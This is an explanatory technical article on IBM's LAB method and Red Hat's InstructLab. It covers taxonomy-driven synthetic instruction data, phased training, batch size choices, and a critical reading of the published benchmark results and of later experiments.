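# The LAB method (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots) behind Red Hat's InstructLab

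## How the LAB method works

LAB (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots) is a method for turning a pre-trained language model into a chatbot, using training examples written by another language model. Shivchander Sudalairaj and five colleagues at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab published it in March 2024. The method starts from a taxonomy, a tree in which people list the knowledge and skills the chatbot should have, with a few hand-written examples of each task. An openly available model, called the teacher, generates many more examples like these and checks them. The pre-trained model, called the student, then trains on this synthetic data in phases.

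In *AI DIY*, an interview in Red Hat Research Quarterly, the LAB author Akash Srivastava traced the idea for LAB to a picture of a taxonomy at a workshop on multilingual models during NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Colleagues built a prototype in three days, before the conference ended.

In May 2024 IBM and Red Hat, an open-source software company that IBM owns, launched InstructLab, which let volunteers add to the taxonomy (Red Hat, 2024). IBM also released several of its Granite language models under an open licence. Until then, by InstructLab's own account, people who improved an open model could only publish a separate copy of it, and they needed to know how to train models. InstructLab's contributors filled in a question-and-answer template in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and submitted it through the code-hosting site GitHub. Red Hat welcomed topics ranging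 from facts about Beyoncé to professional law. One of its sample entries pairs a request for five words that rhyme with "bake" with the answer "wake, lake, steak, make, and quake". The plan was to retrain a shared model on the contributions at regular intervals, but the maintainers split the project up in September 2025.

### Pre-training, tuning and the shortage of examples

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of unlabelled text. This can take thousands of graphics processors and months. The pre-trained model can continue a text but often fails to do what a user asks. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had only been pre-trained. It mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop where it should have.

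Instruction tuning corrects this. The model trains on pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is the log-probability that the model gives to the good response, added up token by token. Preference tuning usually follows. Here people judge which of the model's responses are better, and further training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version.

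Sudalairaj and colleagues call the two stages together "alignment tuning", a narrower use of "alignment" than is common in AI safety research. LAB supplies data and a training recipe only for instruction tuning.

Both kinds of tuning need far less data than pre-training. Red Hat's *What is InstructLab?* contrasts tens of thousands of human annotations with the trillions of tokens in pre-training. But a person has to write or judge each item, which is slow and expensive, and companies that have paid for good examples tend to keep them private. Many developers therefore had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write the examples. Orca 2 and WizardLM, two of the chatbots that Sudalairaj and colleagues compare with their own, learned from GPT-4.

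That route has a legal obstacle, because OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) forbid customers from using the models' output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The terms make exceptions for models that classify or organise data, as long as nobody distributes or sells them, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service. A general-purpose chatbot built on a non-OpenAI model fits neither exception. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* impose a similar ban on individual users.

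LAB's teacher model is Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, and anyone can download its weights. Mixtral is weaker than GPT-4, and much of LAB's design is meant to get good training examples from it despite that.

### The taxonomy

The tree has three main branches: knowledge, foundational skills and compositional skills. Each branch divides into narrower categories, down to leaf nodes that hold a single task.

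Knowledge means facts about a subject. Sudalairaj and colleagues divide this branch by type of document, such as textbooks and technical manuals, and then by field, such as finance or statistics. Each field has a collection of documents and some sample questions and answers. This arrangement lets the curator see which documents the examples will draw on and leave out any without a suitable licence.

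Foundational skills are mathematics, coding, linguistic ability and reasoning. Public datasets already cover these well, so LAB takes its examples from them.

Compositional skills combine knowledge with foundational skills. Sudalairaj and colleagues give the example of a company-wide email about the last quarter's results and the outlook for the coming year. To write it, a model needs to know what revenue, profit and loss are, do some arithmetic, and compose a formal email.

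To add a task, a curator creates a leaf in the right place in the taxonomy and attaches one to three hand-written seed examples, each with an instruction and a response. IBM's documentation for InstructLab set a higher minimum of five examples per skill. Srivastava told Red Hat Research Quarterly that the person makes two lists, one of things the model should know and one of things it should be able to do, and the software converts them into training data.

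### Why the seeds come from a single leaf

One to three examples per task are too few to train on, so the teacher model has to generate more from them. Self-Instruct, an influential earlier method, treats all its seed examples as one pool. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand. For each prompt, they randomly drew six instructions from the hand-written tasks and two from those the model had already generated, and had GPT-3 write new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of shared word sequences, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction. After many rounds, they had 52,445 instructions.

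Sudalairaj and colleagues object to the random draw because eight unrelated tasks amount to an average of the pool and do not point the teacher towards any particular task. The teacher then mostly generates the kinds of request it produces most readily, and too few of the rarer ones. Each LAB prompt contains only seeds from the same leaf, so it concerns one task, and the variety has to come from the tree. If a curator wants the chatbot to handle something unusual, such as limericks about tax law, adding a leaf for it guarantees examples.

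Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, make a related criticism of Self-Instruct, that a model shown a few examples tends to write new instructions that resemble them. That tendency is useful within a LAB leaf, but coverage depends on the curators, since a task that nobody lists gets no examples of its own. It is also hard to tell how much the change in sampling helps, because Sudalairaj and colleagues compare only finished chatbots, which differ in many other ways.

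GLAN, a method Li and colleagues published in February 2024, a few weeks before LAB, also works from a taxonomy but needs no seed examples. GPT-4 drafted a tree of human knowledge and capabilities, and people voted on which parts to keep, which left 126 disciplines. For each discipline, GPT-4 listed 100 to 200 subjects on average, and for each subject it wrote a syllabus of 10 to 30 class sessions with about five key concepts each. It then wrote homework questions, each based on one or two randomly chosen sessions and one to five of their concepts. A session with five concepts allows 31 combinations of concepts, and a pair of sessions allows several hundred. GPT-3.5, a faster but weaker model, answered the questions, producing 10 million question-answer pairs.

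GLAN therefore covers many subjects with very little human work. But it uses OpenAI's models at every step, to generate the tree, the questions and the answers, which raises the terms-of-use problem again. It also has no obvious way to teach a student model anything that OpenAI's models haven't already learned. LAB requires more work from its curators, but they can give the teacher model new material.

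### From one leaf to many examples

LAB has two data generators, one for skills and one for knowledge. The skills generator works in four steps, all using the same teacher model but with a different prompt for each role. The example below uses the quarterly-results email, with sample texts invented for illustration.

Suppose the seed instruction is to write an email to all staff about a quarter in which revenue rose from $10 million to $12 million and costs were $9 million, and to comment briefly on the year ahead. The seed response reports a 20% rise in revenue and a profit of $3 million, then ends with a cautious forecast.

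The teacher first writes questions without answering them. Its prompt contains the seeds from this leaf and a set of principles that new questions must follow. It might write a request for an email explaining why profit fell although sales grew, or for one announcing a hiring freeze after a weak quarter.

Next, the teacher filters out questions that are off topic, potentially harmful, or beyond what a language model can do. For example, a request to look up the company's latest accounts and email everyone would be removed, since the model has no access to the accounts or to a mail server.

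The teacher then answers the questions that remain. Sudalairaj and colleagues give it one of two personas for this: a precise one for science, mathematics and data extraction, and a creative one for writing and role-play. The seed responses in the leaf also guide the style. (The quarterly email falls somewhere between the two personas, as it needs both correct figures and decent prose.)

Finally, the teacher rates each question-answer pair from 1 to 3, and LAB drops pairs that are wrong, irrelevant or contrary to the principles. This step should remove, for example, an email that gives the rise from $10 million to $12 million as 25% instead of 20%.

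Both the questions and the answers are worth checking. Self-Instruct filtered its output with simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition. A member of the Self-Instruct team reviewed 200 of the resulting examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. GPT-3 was much weaker than Mixtral, so the figures do not carry over to LAB, but they show that a sensible question is easier to generate than a correct answer.

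The weak point is that the same teacher model generates the data and rates it. IBM Research's *Model Card for Granite-7b-lab*, which documents a chatbot IBM made with LAB, confirms this. Rating the data under a different prompt can catch occasional errors, but it is less likely to catch mistakes caused by gaps in the teacher's training, because the same gaps affect the rating.

### Knowledge from documents

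No public model has trained on a company's internal manuals, so even GPT-4 could only guess at their contents. For knowledge leaves, which cover facts, LAB therefore gives the teacher the documents along with the seed questions and answers, and has it write new questions and answers based on the text. The teacher then checks each answer against the document and rejects any that it does not support.

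Suppose that, according to its manual, a water pump needs a new filter after 400 hours of use. The teacher model could generate a question about how often to replace the filter and answer it from that line. If its answer were "every six months", the pair should fail the check, even if that is reasonable advice for pumps in general. The teacher only has to extract the answer correctly from the manual, which is much easier than answering from general knowledge of pumps. But a mistake in the manual would go straight into the training data.

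Companies often use another method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to give chatbots access to documents. When a user asks a question, software searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. RAG doesn't change the model's weights, whereas LAB trains the content into them, so the student model has to answer without the document at hand. Red Hat presents the two as solutions to different problems and suggests that users can combine them.

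### Training in phases

With the data ready, the student trains on it in a fixed order. Knowledge tuning comes first, in two steps, and skills tuning follows.

| Phase | New training data | Samples | Data replayed from earlier | Updates per pass over the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tuning, step 1 | Short knowledge samples | 630,000 | None | about 164 |
| Knowledge tuning, step 2 | Long knowledge samples and foundational skills | 230,000 | Step 1 | about 60 |
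| Skills tuning | Compositional skills | 550,000 | Steps 1 and 2 | about 143 |

The sample counts add up to 1.41 million, but elsewhere in the paper Sudalairaj and colleagues report generating 1.2 million samples, 617,000 for knowledge and 588,000 for skills. Foundational skills came from public datasets and may not count as generated, but that does not fully explain the difference, since the short knowledge samples alone exceed 617,000.

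Training in sequence risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the student loses what it learned before as its weights adapt to new material. LAB counters this with a replay buffer, which mixes data from earlier phases into later ones. A student learning to write emails still sees questions from the textbooks. Sudalairaj and colleagues report that starting with knowledge and foundational skills gives significantly better benchmark scores. However, in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), Pareja, Nayak and colleagues, including five of the six LAB authors, found no significant difference between phased training and training on everything at once.

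LAB also uses an unusually large batch size, with the student processing 3,840 examples before each update to its weights. One pass over the 630,000 short knowledge samples therefore takes about 164 updates. TULU, a widely used open recipe for instruction tuning, has a batch size of 128 and would need more than 4,900 updates for the same data. Sudalairaj and colleagues chose the large batch for stability, since each update then averages over many different tasks. Developers with few processors can still follow the recipe through gradient accumulation, in which they run small batches one after another and add up the corrections before changing the weights.

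The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for students based on Meta's Llama models and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for those based on Mistral's. It rises linearly to that value during a warm-up at the start, which Pareja and colleagues give as 25 updates for LAB in their own experiments. Many recipes then lower the rate towards zero along a cosine curve. Sudalairaj and colleagues advise against doing this between phases because they found that it could destabilise the next phase. They suggest that a model trained at a rate near zero settles into a narrow region of good solutions and has trouble taking in new data.

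Each phase after the first continues from the previous phase's best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. For knowledge tuning, Sudalairaj and colleagues choose the checkpoint using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For skills tuning, they use MT-Bench, in which a strong language model grades two-turn conversations. They prefer fairly early checkpoints, even when later ones score higher on these tests, because they found that the early ones generalise more reliably.

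IBM's descriptions of the recipe disagree on when the student model learns foundational skills. In the 2024 paper, it learns them during knowledge tuning, together with the long knowledge samples. In IBM Research's model card for Granite-7b-lab, it learns them during skills tuning, alongside the compositional skills. The datasets of Pareja and colleagues are closer to the model card. Their last phase includes logical reasoning and coding along with poetry and email writing, while their first phase consists of simple template-based instructions that get the model used to following requests. The order in the table is the one used for the 2024 paper's results, but other models with the LAB label may have followed a different one.

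## The benchmark results in the 2024 paper

Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*, used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to generate about 1.2 million synthetic examples and trained two student models on them. Labradorite-13B started from Meta's Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters, and Merlinite-7B from Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion. They compared each student model with other developers' chatbots built on the same base model, so that pre-training was roughly the same and most of the difference came from tuning.

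Newer models have long since surpassed all of these, so the scores are now useful only as evidence about the method. Mistral AI retired the last version of Mistral 7B in March 2025, according to its model page *Mistral 7B* (2024).

"LAB: Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots" compares Labradorite with Llama-2-13B-Chat, Orca-2 and WizardLM-13B. Meta trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on data from human annotators, using instruction tuning and then RLHF. Orca-2 and WizardLM-13B were both trained with GPT-4 as the teacher. The paper compares Merlinite with Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, which it describes as trained on public instruction datasets, and Zephyr-7B-beta, which was trained with GPT-4 as the teacher and also went through preference tuning.

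| Chatbot | Base model | Teacher or data source | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama 2 13B | Human annotators | 6.65 | 54.58 | 34.80 |
| Orca-2 | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 6.15 | 60.37 | 48.22 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 7.20 | 54.83 | 43.75 |
| **Labradorite-13B** | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 7.23 | 58.89 | 40.11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral 7B | Public datasets | 6.84 | 60.37 | 41.85 |
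| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 61.07 | 34.04 |
| **Merlinite-7B** | Mistral 7B | Mixtral | 7.66 | 64.88 | 44.58 |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also reports results on three multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a passage) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Labradorite came first in its group on all three. Merlinite came first in its group on ARC and Winogrande, but scored 84.37 on HellaSwag, behind Mistral-7B-Instruct's 84.76.

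Labradorite's losses are larger than some of its wins. Orca-2 beat it by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 8 on GSM8K, and WizardLM also beat it on GSM8K. But Orca-2 has the lowest MT-Bench score in the table, more than a point below Labradorite's, so the ranking depends heavily on the test.

Labradorite's 0.03 lead over WizardLM on MT-Bench is effectively a tie. The test has 80 two-turn questions, so a 0.03 gap amounts to about five extra points across 160 graded answers. Repeated runs of the same model can vary by more than that. IBM's *Model Card for Merlinite-7B-pt*, which describes a later version of Merlinite with preference tuning added, lists five MT-Bench runs with scores from 7.80 to 7.96. The card's headline score is the highest of the five, and the average was 7.85. Sudalairaj and colleagues averaged three runs for each of their own models, which reduces the noise, but they took the rivals'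 MT-Bench scores from a public leaderboard.

### Two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct

The Mistral row of the table contains a mistake. The paper's text identifies the model as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, but 6.84 is the score of its predecessor, v0.1. Mistral AI released v0.1 in September 2023, and its paper *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives that model a score of 6.84 ± 0.07 on MT-Bench. Version 0.2 followed on 11 December, when Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) reported its score as 7.6. The stronger version had been public for more than two months when the LAB paper appeared in March 2024.

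IBM's page for Merlinite soon included the newer figure. On 5 March 2024 a contributor, abhi1092, proposed a separate row for v0.2 (*Adding Mistral-7b instruct numbers*), and a second contributor accepted it the same day. The page already listed a score of 6.84 for v0.1, and abhi1092 took the 7.6 for v0.2 from Mistral AI's announcement. The newer score reduces Merlinite's lead over Mistral AI's chatbot on MT-Bench from 0.82 to 0.06.

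The other scores in the paper's Mistral row probably belong to v0.2. All five are within two points of the ones that abhi1092 listed for v0.2; on MMLU, for example, the scores are 60.37 and 60.78. The leaderboard that the paper cites gives v0.1 a much lower MMLU score, 55.4, in its data for 15 February 2024 (gblazex's *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*). For Llama-2-13B-Chat, WizardLM and Zephyr, the paper and the leaderboard agree on MMLU to within about two points, so a gap of five for Mistral would be odd if both had tested the same model. The most likely explanation is that Sudalairaj and colleagues ran the other tests on v0.2 and copied v0.1's MT-Bench score from the leaderboard, whose file has no row for v0.2.

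If so, the correction matters only for MT-Bench. Merlinite still beats the v0.2 scores on IBM's page by about 4 points on MMLU and 4.5 on GSM8K. It leads slightly on ARC and Winogrande and trails slightly on HellaSwag.

Merlinite and v0.2 may also have different bases. IBM's page lists both as built on Mistral-7B-v0.1, but Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, a model description on Microsoft's Azure service, calls v0.2 a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2, a revised base that can take in 32,000 tokens at a time instead of 8,000. If so, some of the difference between the two chatbots could come from the base. The 0.06 lead is also small enough that it could disappear or triple depending on who ran the test. In another group's test, reported in the model card *CapybaraHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, v0.2 averaged 7.47 on MT-Bench, well below Mistral AI's own figure.

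### Whether Merlinite was the best Mistral chatbot

Sudalairaj and colleagues write that they compared Merlinite with Zephyr because Zephyr had the highest MT-Bench score on the leaderboard of any model based on Mistral 7B. They conclude that Merlinite had overtaken the best of these models, but in the leaderboard's February data, Starling-LM-7B-alpha scores 8.09 and OpenChat-3.5 scores 7.81, both above Merlinite's 7.66 and Zephyr's 7.34.

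Starling and Merlinite are both built on Mistral 7B. Zhu, Frick and colleagues explain in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* that they trained Starling from OpenChat 3.5, which others had based on Mistral-7B-v0.1. Starling's base was public well before the LAB paper. In December 2023, LMSYS, the group that runs the leaderboard, listed Starling, OpenChat and Zephyr as fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). People who compared chatbots' answers on the group's site rated Starling and OpenChat above Zephyr, at 1083 and 1077 against 1045.

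The corresponding claim about Llama 2 is better supported. No 13-billion-parameter model in the February data has a higher MT-Bench score than WizardLM's 7.20. Labradorite scored 0.03 higher, which is close enough to count as a tie.

### Choosing checkpoints with the same tests

MMLU and MT-Bench, which guided the choice of checkpoints, are also among the reported results. The trouble with this is that the highest of several noisy scores is usually a bit too high. Suppose that seven checkpoints, one for each pass over the skills data, are all equally good, with a true MT-Bench score of $\mu$. If each measured score $s_i$ has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

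$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s_1, \dots, s_7)\big] \approx \mu + 1.35\,\sigma.$$

The spread of the five Merlinite-7B-pt runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.07. Picking the top checkpoint would then add roughly 0.09 to the score, which is more than Labradorite's lead over WizardLM or Merlinite's lead over Mistral v0.2.

That is only an illustration, since the paper does not give the number of checkpoints compared. The real effect would be smaller because the researchers did not always choose the top scorer. If they reran the test on the chosen checkpoint, the luck of the first run would also drop out, but they would still have chosen a checkpoint that suited those 80 questions. MMLU is less of a concern because it guided the choice only in the middle of training, and Merlinite leads Zephyr on it by nearly 4 points.

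The other four tests had no stated role in choosing checkpoints, which makes them a fairer comparison. Merlinite leads Zephyr by a quarter of a point or less on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and by 10.5 points on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. Labradorite leads WizardLM by 1.5 points on ARC, 0.5 on HellaSwag and 3.2 on Winogrande, but trails it by 3.6 on GSM8K. Except in mathematics, where the results are mixed, the LAB models are level with their GPT-4-taught rivals or slightly ahead.

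### Taxonomy, phases or sheer volume

LAB differs from earlier recipes in its taxonomy, its phases, its batch size and its volume of data. The paper has no experiment that changes one of these and keeps the others fixed, so a good score for Merlinite could come from any of them.

The most useful missing experiment would test the taxonomy. Mixtral would generate another 1.2 million examples from the same seeds, but with the seeds drawn at random from the whole pool, as in Self-Instruct, and a second copy of Mistral 7B would be trained on those examples. If that copy did just as well, the taxonomy would have added little to these scores. Training another copy on all the LAB data at once would test the effect of the phases, and training one on a tenth of the data would test the effect of volume. Sudalairaj and colleagues report a benefit from their phase order but print no scores to support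 it.

The choice of base model also has a large effect. In a later model card, IBM Research lists Granite-7b-lab, a chatbot made from IBM's own Granite 7B with the same method and teacher. It scored 6.69 on MT-Bench and 51.91 on MMLU, 0.97 and 13 points below Merlinite. The MT-Bench gap is about three times the gap between Merlinite and Zephyr, which have the same base model but different tuning.

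### Forgetting and new knowledge

Sudalairaj and colleagues say that LAB adds knowledge and skills without catastrophic forgetting, and cite good results on the knowledge and reasoning tests as evidence. Measuring forgetting requires scores from before and after training, and the table has none for the untuned Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B. Merlinite's MMLU score, the highest in the table, does make severe forgetting of general knowledge unlikely. But a model can gain on some subjects while losing others, and the six tests would not reveal a loss in, say, French or an uncommon programming language.

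It would have been easy to check whether the replay buffer works. MMLU scores were already available for the checkpoint at the end of knowledge tuning, and the paper could have compared them with the final scores, ideally along with those of a third model trained without replay.

The paper also does not test the most distinctive part of the method, the use of documents to teach a subject that the teacher model does not know. MMLU covers subjects such as law, medicine and history, which Mixtral already handles fairly well; it scored 70.6 in the February leaderboard data, higher than either student. A real test would use LAB to teach the student from a document published after Mixtral's training, such as the manual for a new machine, and the student would then answer questions without seeing the manual. The untuned model would need to answer the same questions, to check that the student had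 learned the answers from LAB and could not simply guess them. Without such a test, the claim that LAB can go beyond the teacher's knowledge rests on the design of the data generator.

### Mixtral in place of GPT-4

The finding least affected by these problems is that LAB, using examples from an openly available teacher model, produced chatbots that matched WizardLM and Zephyr, both taught by GPT-4, on this set of tests. Checkpoint selection could explain a narrow win on MT-Bench, but it would need a much stronger effect to hide a serious deficit across all six tests. GPT-4 is also the judge for MT-Bench, so if it favours answers that resemble its own, this would have helped WizardLM and Zephyr.

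Merlinite also achieved this with instruction tuning alone, whereas Zephyr had preference tuning as well. When IBM researchers later added preference tuning to Merlinite, again using Mixtral and no human annotators, its MT-Bench average rose from 7.66 to 7.85 and its GSM8K score from 44.58 to 48.67, while its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points. It still scored below Starling's 8.09 on MT-Bench. Starling was trained on answers that GPT-4 had ranked, and its licence forbids using it to compete with OpenAI. A company may prefer Merlinite despite its slightly lower score, because its ordinary open licence has no such condition.

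Mixtral was a capable teacher. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports an MT-Bench score of 8.30, close to the 8.39 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and below GPT-4's 8.96 to 9.18. Mistral AI had already put Mixtral through instruction tuning and then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses. LAB's student models were trained using the resulting model, so Mistral AI had already done part of the work that LAB saves. Sudalairaj and colleagues tried only one teacher, so the results don't show how weak a teacher could be before the method stopped working.

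"LAB: Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots" puts the cost of using Mixtral at "orders of magnitude less" than GPT-4, but gives no figures. Mixtral is free to download, but the processors that run it cost money. LAB also runs it several times for each skills example, and the filters then discard some of the examples. Supporting the claim would require the processor time used to generate the 1.2 million examples, the price of having GPT-4 produce the same number at similar quality, and the hours people spent building the taxonomy.

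## Later experiments and outside assessments

No group independent of IBM and Red Hat appears to have published a replication of LAB, so the best later evidence comes from its own developers. Pareja and colleagues released their experiments in December 2024 and presented them at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. All thirteen, including the five LAB authors, worked or interned at one of the two companies. Their advice to drop part of LAB's recipe is more credible because they had good reason to want the recipe confirmed.

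### Phased and stacked training

The main experiment used IBM's Granite 7B and 825,487 training examples, many of which a teacher model had written from a LAB taxonomy. In phased training, the student model learned instruction-following, then knowledge, then complex skills. In stacked training, it learned from all the data at once. The other settings followed LAB. Pareja and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 3B, except that the first phase used examples with short answers and the second used those with long ones.

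| Test | Granite 7B, untuned | Granite 7B, stacked | Granite 7B, phased | Llama 3B, untuned | Llama 3B, stacked | Llama 3B, phased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 48 | 53 | 52 | 56 | 57 | 53 |
| MT-Bench | – | 6.77 | 6.76 | – | 5.00 | 4.30 |
| ARC (%) | 78 | 76 | 74 | 78 | 78 | 75 |
| GSM8K (%) | 11 | 39 | 37 | 27 | 51 | 45 |

The two approaches perform about equally well on Granite. A gap of one point on MMLU or 0.01 on MT-Bench means little, especially because Pareja and colleagues used a single random seed and so could not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

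The difference in processor time is much clearer. Stacked training reached its best MMLU score after 3.7 million samples, or about four and a half passes over the data, while phased training needed 7.9 million. The figures for MT-Bench were 4.4 million and 8.1 million. Processor time rises with the number of samples, so phasing roughly doubled it. Phasing also takes extra work to run, because a developer has to train past the best checkpoint in each phase to identify it.

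Sudalairaj and colleagues reported that their phase order improved scores, but they don't say what they compared it with, so it is unclear how badly the Granite result damages LAB's case for phases. If they compared it with stacked training, that result contradicts them. If they compared it with the reverse order, they may well be right, but a developer could avoid the problem by not ordering the data at all.

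This was not quite LAB's recipe. The phases held different material from those in the 2024 paper, and Pareja and colleagues mention no replay buffer in the main experiment. If there was none, they tested a weaker form of phased training, and it still tied with stacked training. Adding replay might have raised its scores, but it would also have raised the number of samples. A large buffer would also make phased training more like stacked training. Sudalairaj and colleagues don't give the size of theirs, but if they replayed all the earlier data, the final phase of their training was effectively stacked.

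The split by answer length is closer to LAB, which also puts short answers before long ones during knowledge tuning. Sudalairaj and colleagues report that this order helped. Pareja and colleagues tried the split on Granite 7B too, dividing the whole dataset in half and replaying 1% of the short examples in the second phase. Stacked training scored slightly higher on every test, but the difference was not significant.

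On Llama 3B, the phased model scored 0.7 lower on MT-Bench than the stacked model and three points lower than the untuned Llama on both MMLU and ARC. The stacked model matched or beat the untuned one on both. The 2024 paper lacks this before-and-after comparison. The result suggests that phased training can cause some forgetting, at least with so little replay, but it comes from one run on one small model. Pareja and colleagues also report a better MMLU score for stacked training on Granite 3B, but there they also doubled the batch size, so either change could explain the gain.

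### Batch size and learning rate

Later experiments give more support to LAB's use of large batches. With stacked training on Granite 7B, raising the batch size from 128 to 3,840, LAB's usual setting, increased the MT-Bench score from 6.41 to 6.77 and the MMLU score by one point. The MT-Bench gain is about five times the standard deviation across repeated MT-Bench runs of Merlinite-7B-pt, but those runs reflect only the noise in testing a finished model, and retraining would add more.

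Larger batches needed more training, with the best MT-Bench score coming after 1.8 million samples at the small batch size and 4.4 million at the larger one. Doubling the batch again, to 7,680, raised the best score by only 0.06 and took 8.6 million samples. The small batch was ahead early in training, so it may suit a developer who can't train for long. Pareja and colleagues suspect that large batches help because less noisy updates keep the weights closer to their pre-trained values.

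The larger batch also helped when Granite 7B was trained on the TULU dataset, a mixture of human and GPT-4 examples, instead of LAB's data. It gave better results on four of five tests, raising the MMLU score from 48% to 50% and the GSM8K score from 25% to 28%.

Those figures can't be fairly compared with the 53% and 39% that Granite reached with the LAB-style data because the scoring evidently differed, even though the base model and batch size were the same. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the TULU-trained model got 44% and the LAB-trained one 10%, a gap far too wide to come from the training data. Even a fair comparison of the two datasets would not show whether the taxonomy was responsible for any difference. None of these experiments tests that, since the phased and stacked models learned from the same examples.

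Pareja and colleagues' other results mostly support LAB's settings or simplify them:

- **Learning rate.** The best values they found for Mistral and for Granite, which shares Llama's architecture, were the ones in the 2024 paper. Raising Granite's rate fivefold cut its MT-Bench score from 6.76 to 6.47.
- **Warm-up.** Starting at the full learning rate worked as well as warming up over 25 or 100 updates. Sudalairaj and colleagues had recommended a long warm-up and list values of 385 for Labradorite and 800 for Merlinite, presumably also in updates. The later test does not go that high, but it gives no reason to think that a warm-up is needed.
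- **Cosine decay.** A constant rate scored 6.76 on MT-Bench against 6.68 with decay, and MMLU was level. This test seems to cover only the last phase, so it can't check LAB's warning against decay between phases. In stacked training the question does not arise.

Pareja and colleagues recommend that developers tuning small models keep LAB's batch size and learning rate but drop its training phases. They caution that they tested no models above 7 billion parameters.

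### Red Hat's cybersecurity test

Red Hat has also tested the preference-tuned Merlinite-7B-pt on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. A language model used RAG to generate the questions from standards, research papers and books, and people then checked them. The table gives accuracy on the smallest and largest versions of the test for some of the 7-billion-parameter chatbots.

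| Chatbot | 80 questions (%) | 10,000 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.50 | 83.56 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 91.25 | 80.72 |
| **Merlinite-7B-pt** | 86.25 | 79.63 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 91.25 | 78.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.75 | 74.82 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 80.94 | 65.00 |

Merlinite was almost four points behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 10,000 questions by Red Hat's own figures, although Red Hat writes that Merlinite overtook it. Merlinite did overtake the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so the writer may have confused the two Qwen models.

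Merlinite's 4.8-point lead over Mistral AI's own chatbot on 10,000 questions is too large to be explained by chance, and it is consistent with Merlinite's earlier lead over the same chatbot on MMLU. But the two models may have been tested differently. Red Hat lists only IBM and InstructLab models among those it ran, so the other scores probably come from CyberMetric's public leaderboard. Zephyr's 80.94% looks like an average of several runs, because a single run of 80 questions can only produce multiples of 1.25%. Red Hat also removed randomness from its models' answers, while the original test script uses each model's default setting.

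Preference tuning could also account for some of Merlinite's score. Red Hat did not use InstructLab to teach the model any cybersecurity before the test, so the result reflects Merlinite's general knowledge. It does not show how well LAB adds a specialist subject, which is what Red Hat's customers would want to know.

IBM's standard chatbot, Granite-3.0-8b-instruct, ranked first among the 8-billion-parameter models Red Hat tested, with an average of 83.61% across the four sizes of the test. Red Hat also tested Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community, an InstructLab model from the same Granite generation, which evidently scored lower, so LAB did not beat IBM's ordinary tuning on this test.

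### Industry analysts

Analysts outside IBM and Red Hat have written about InstructLab, mostly favourably, but without measuring anything. The most careful was Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, whose *InstructLab* (2024), published a week after the launch, left the question of efficacy open. O'Grady disclosed that IBM and Red Hat are both RedMonk customers.

O'Grady was more interested in what would follow if InstructLab worked. Software companies have decades of practice handling ownership of source code, but a contribution to a language model can be almost any kind of text, and O'Grady doubted that suitable licences and procedures existed. InstructLab required contributors to submit a file naming the source and author of their material, but somebody still had to check it. O'Grady expected individual developers to welcome the lower barrier to contributing, but was less sure that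 their employers would.

Opus Research (2024) was sceptical of fine-tuning, citing a Bloomberg financial model that performed worse than the general-purpose GPT-3.5. It still concluded that InstructLab could open "a new era for enterprise AI", but reported no test of whether InstructLab avoids the problem Bloomberg had. It does not say whether IBM or Red Hat is a client.

Opus Research also states that companies can use InstructLab without specialised hardware. This is true of small demonstrations. For serious use, *Fine-tuning IBM Granite language models for enterprise applications*, a tutorial by Roy, Azraq and colleagues at IBM and Red Hat, uses a server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors to teach a Granite model a single topic.

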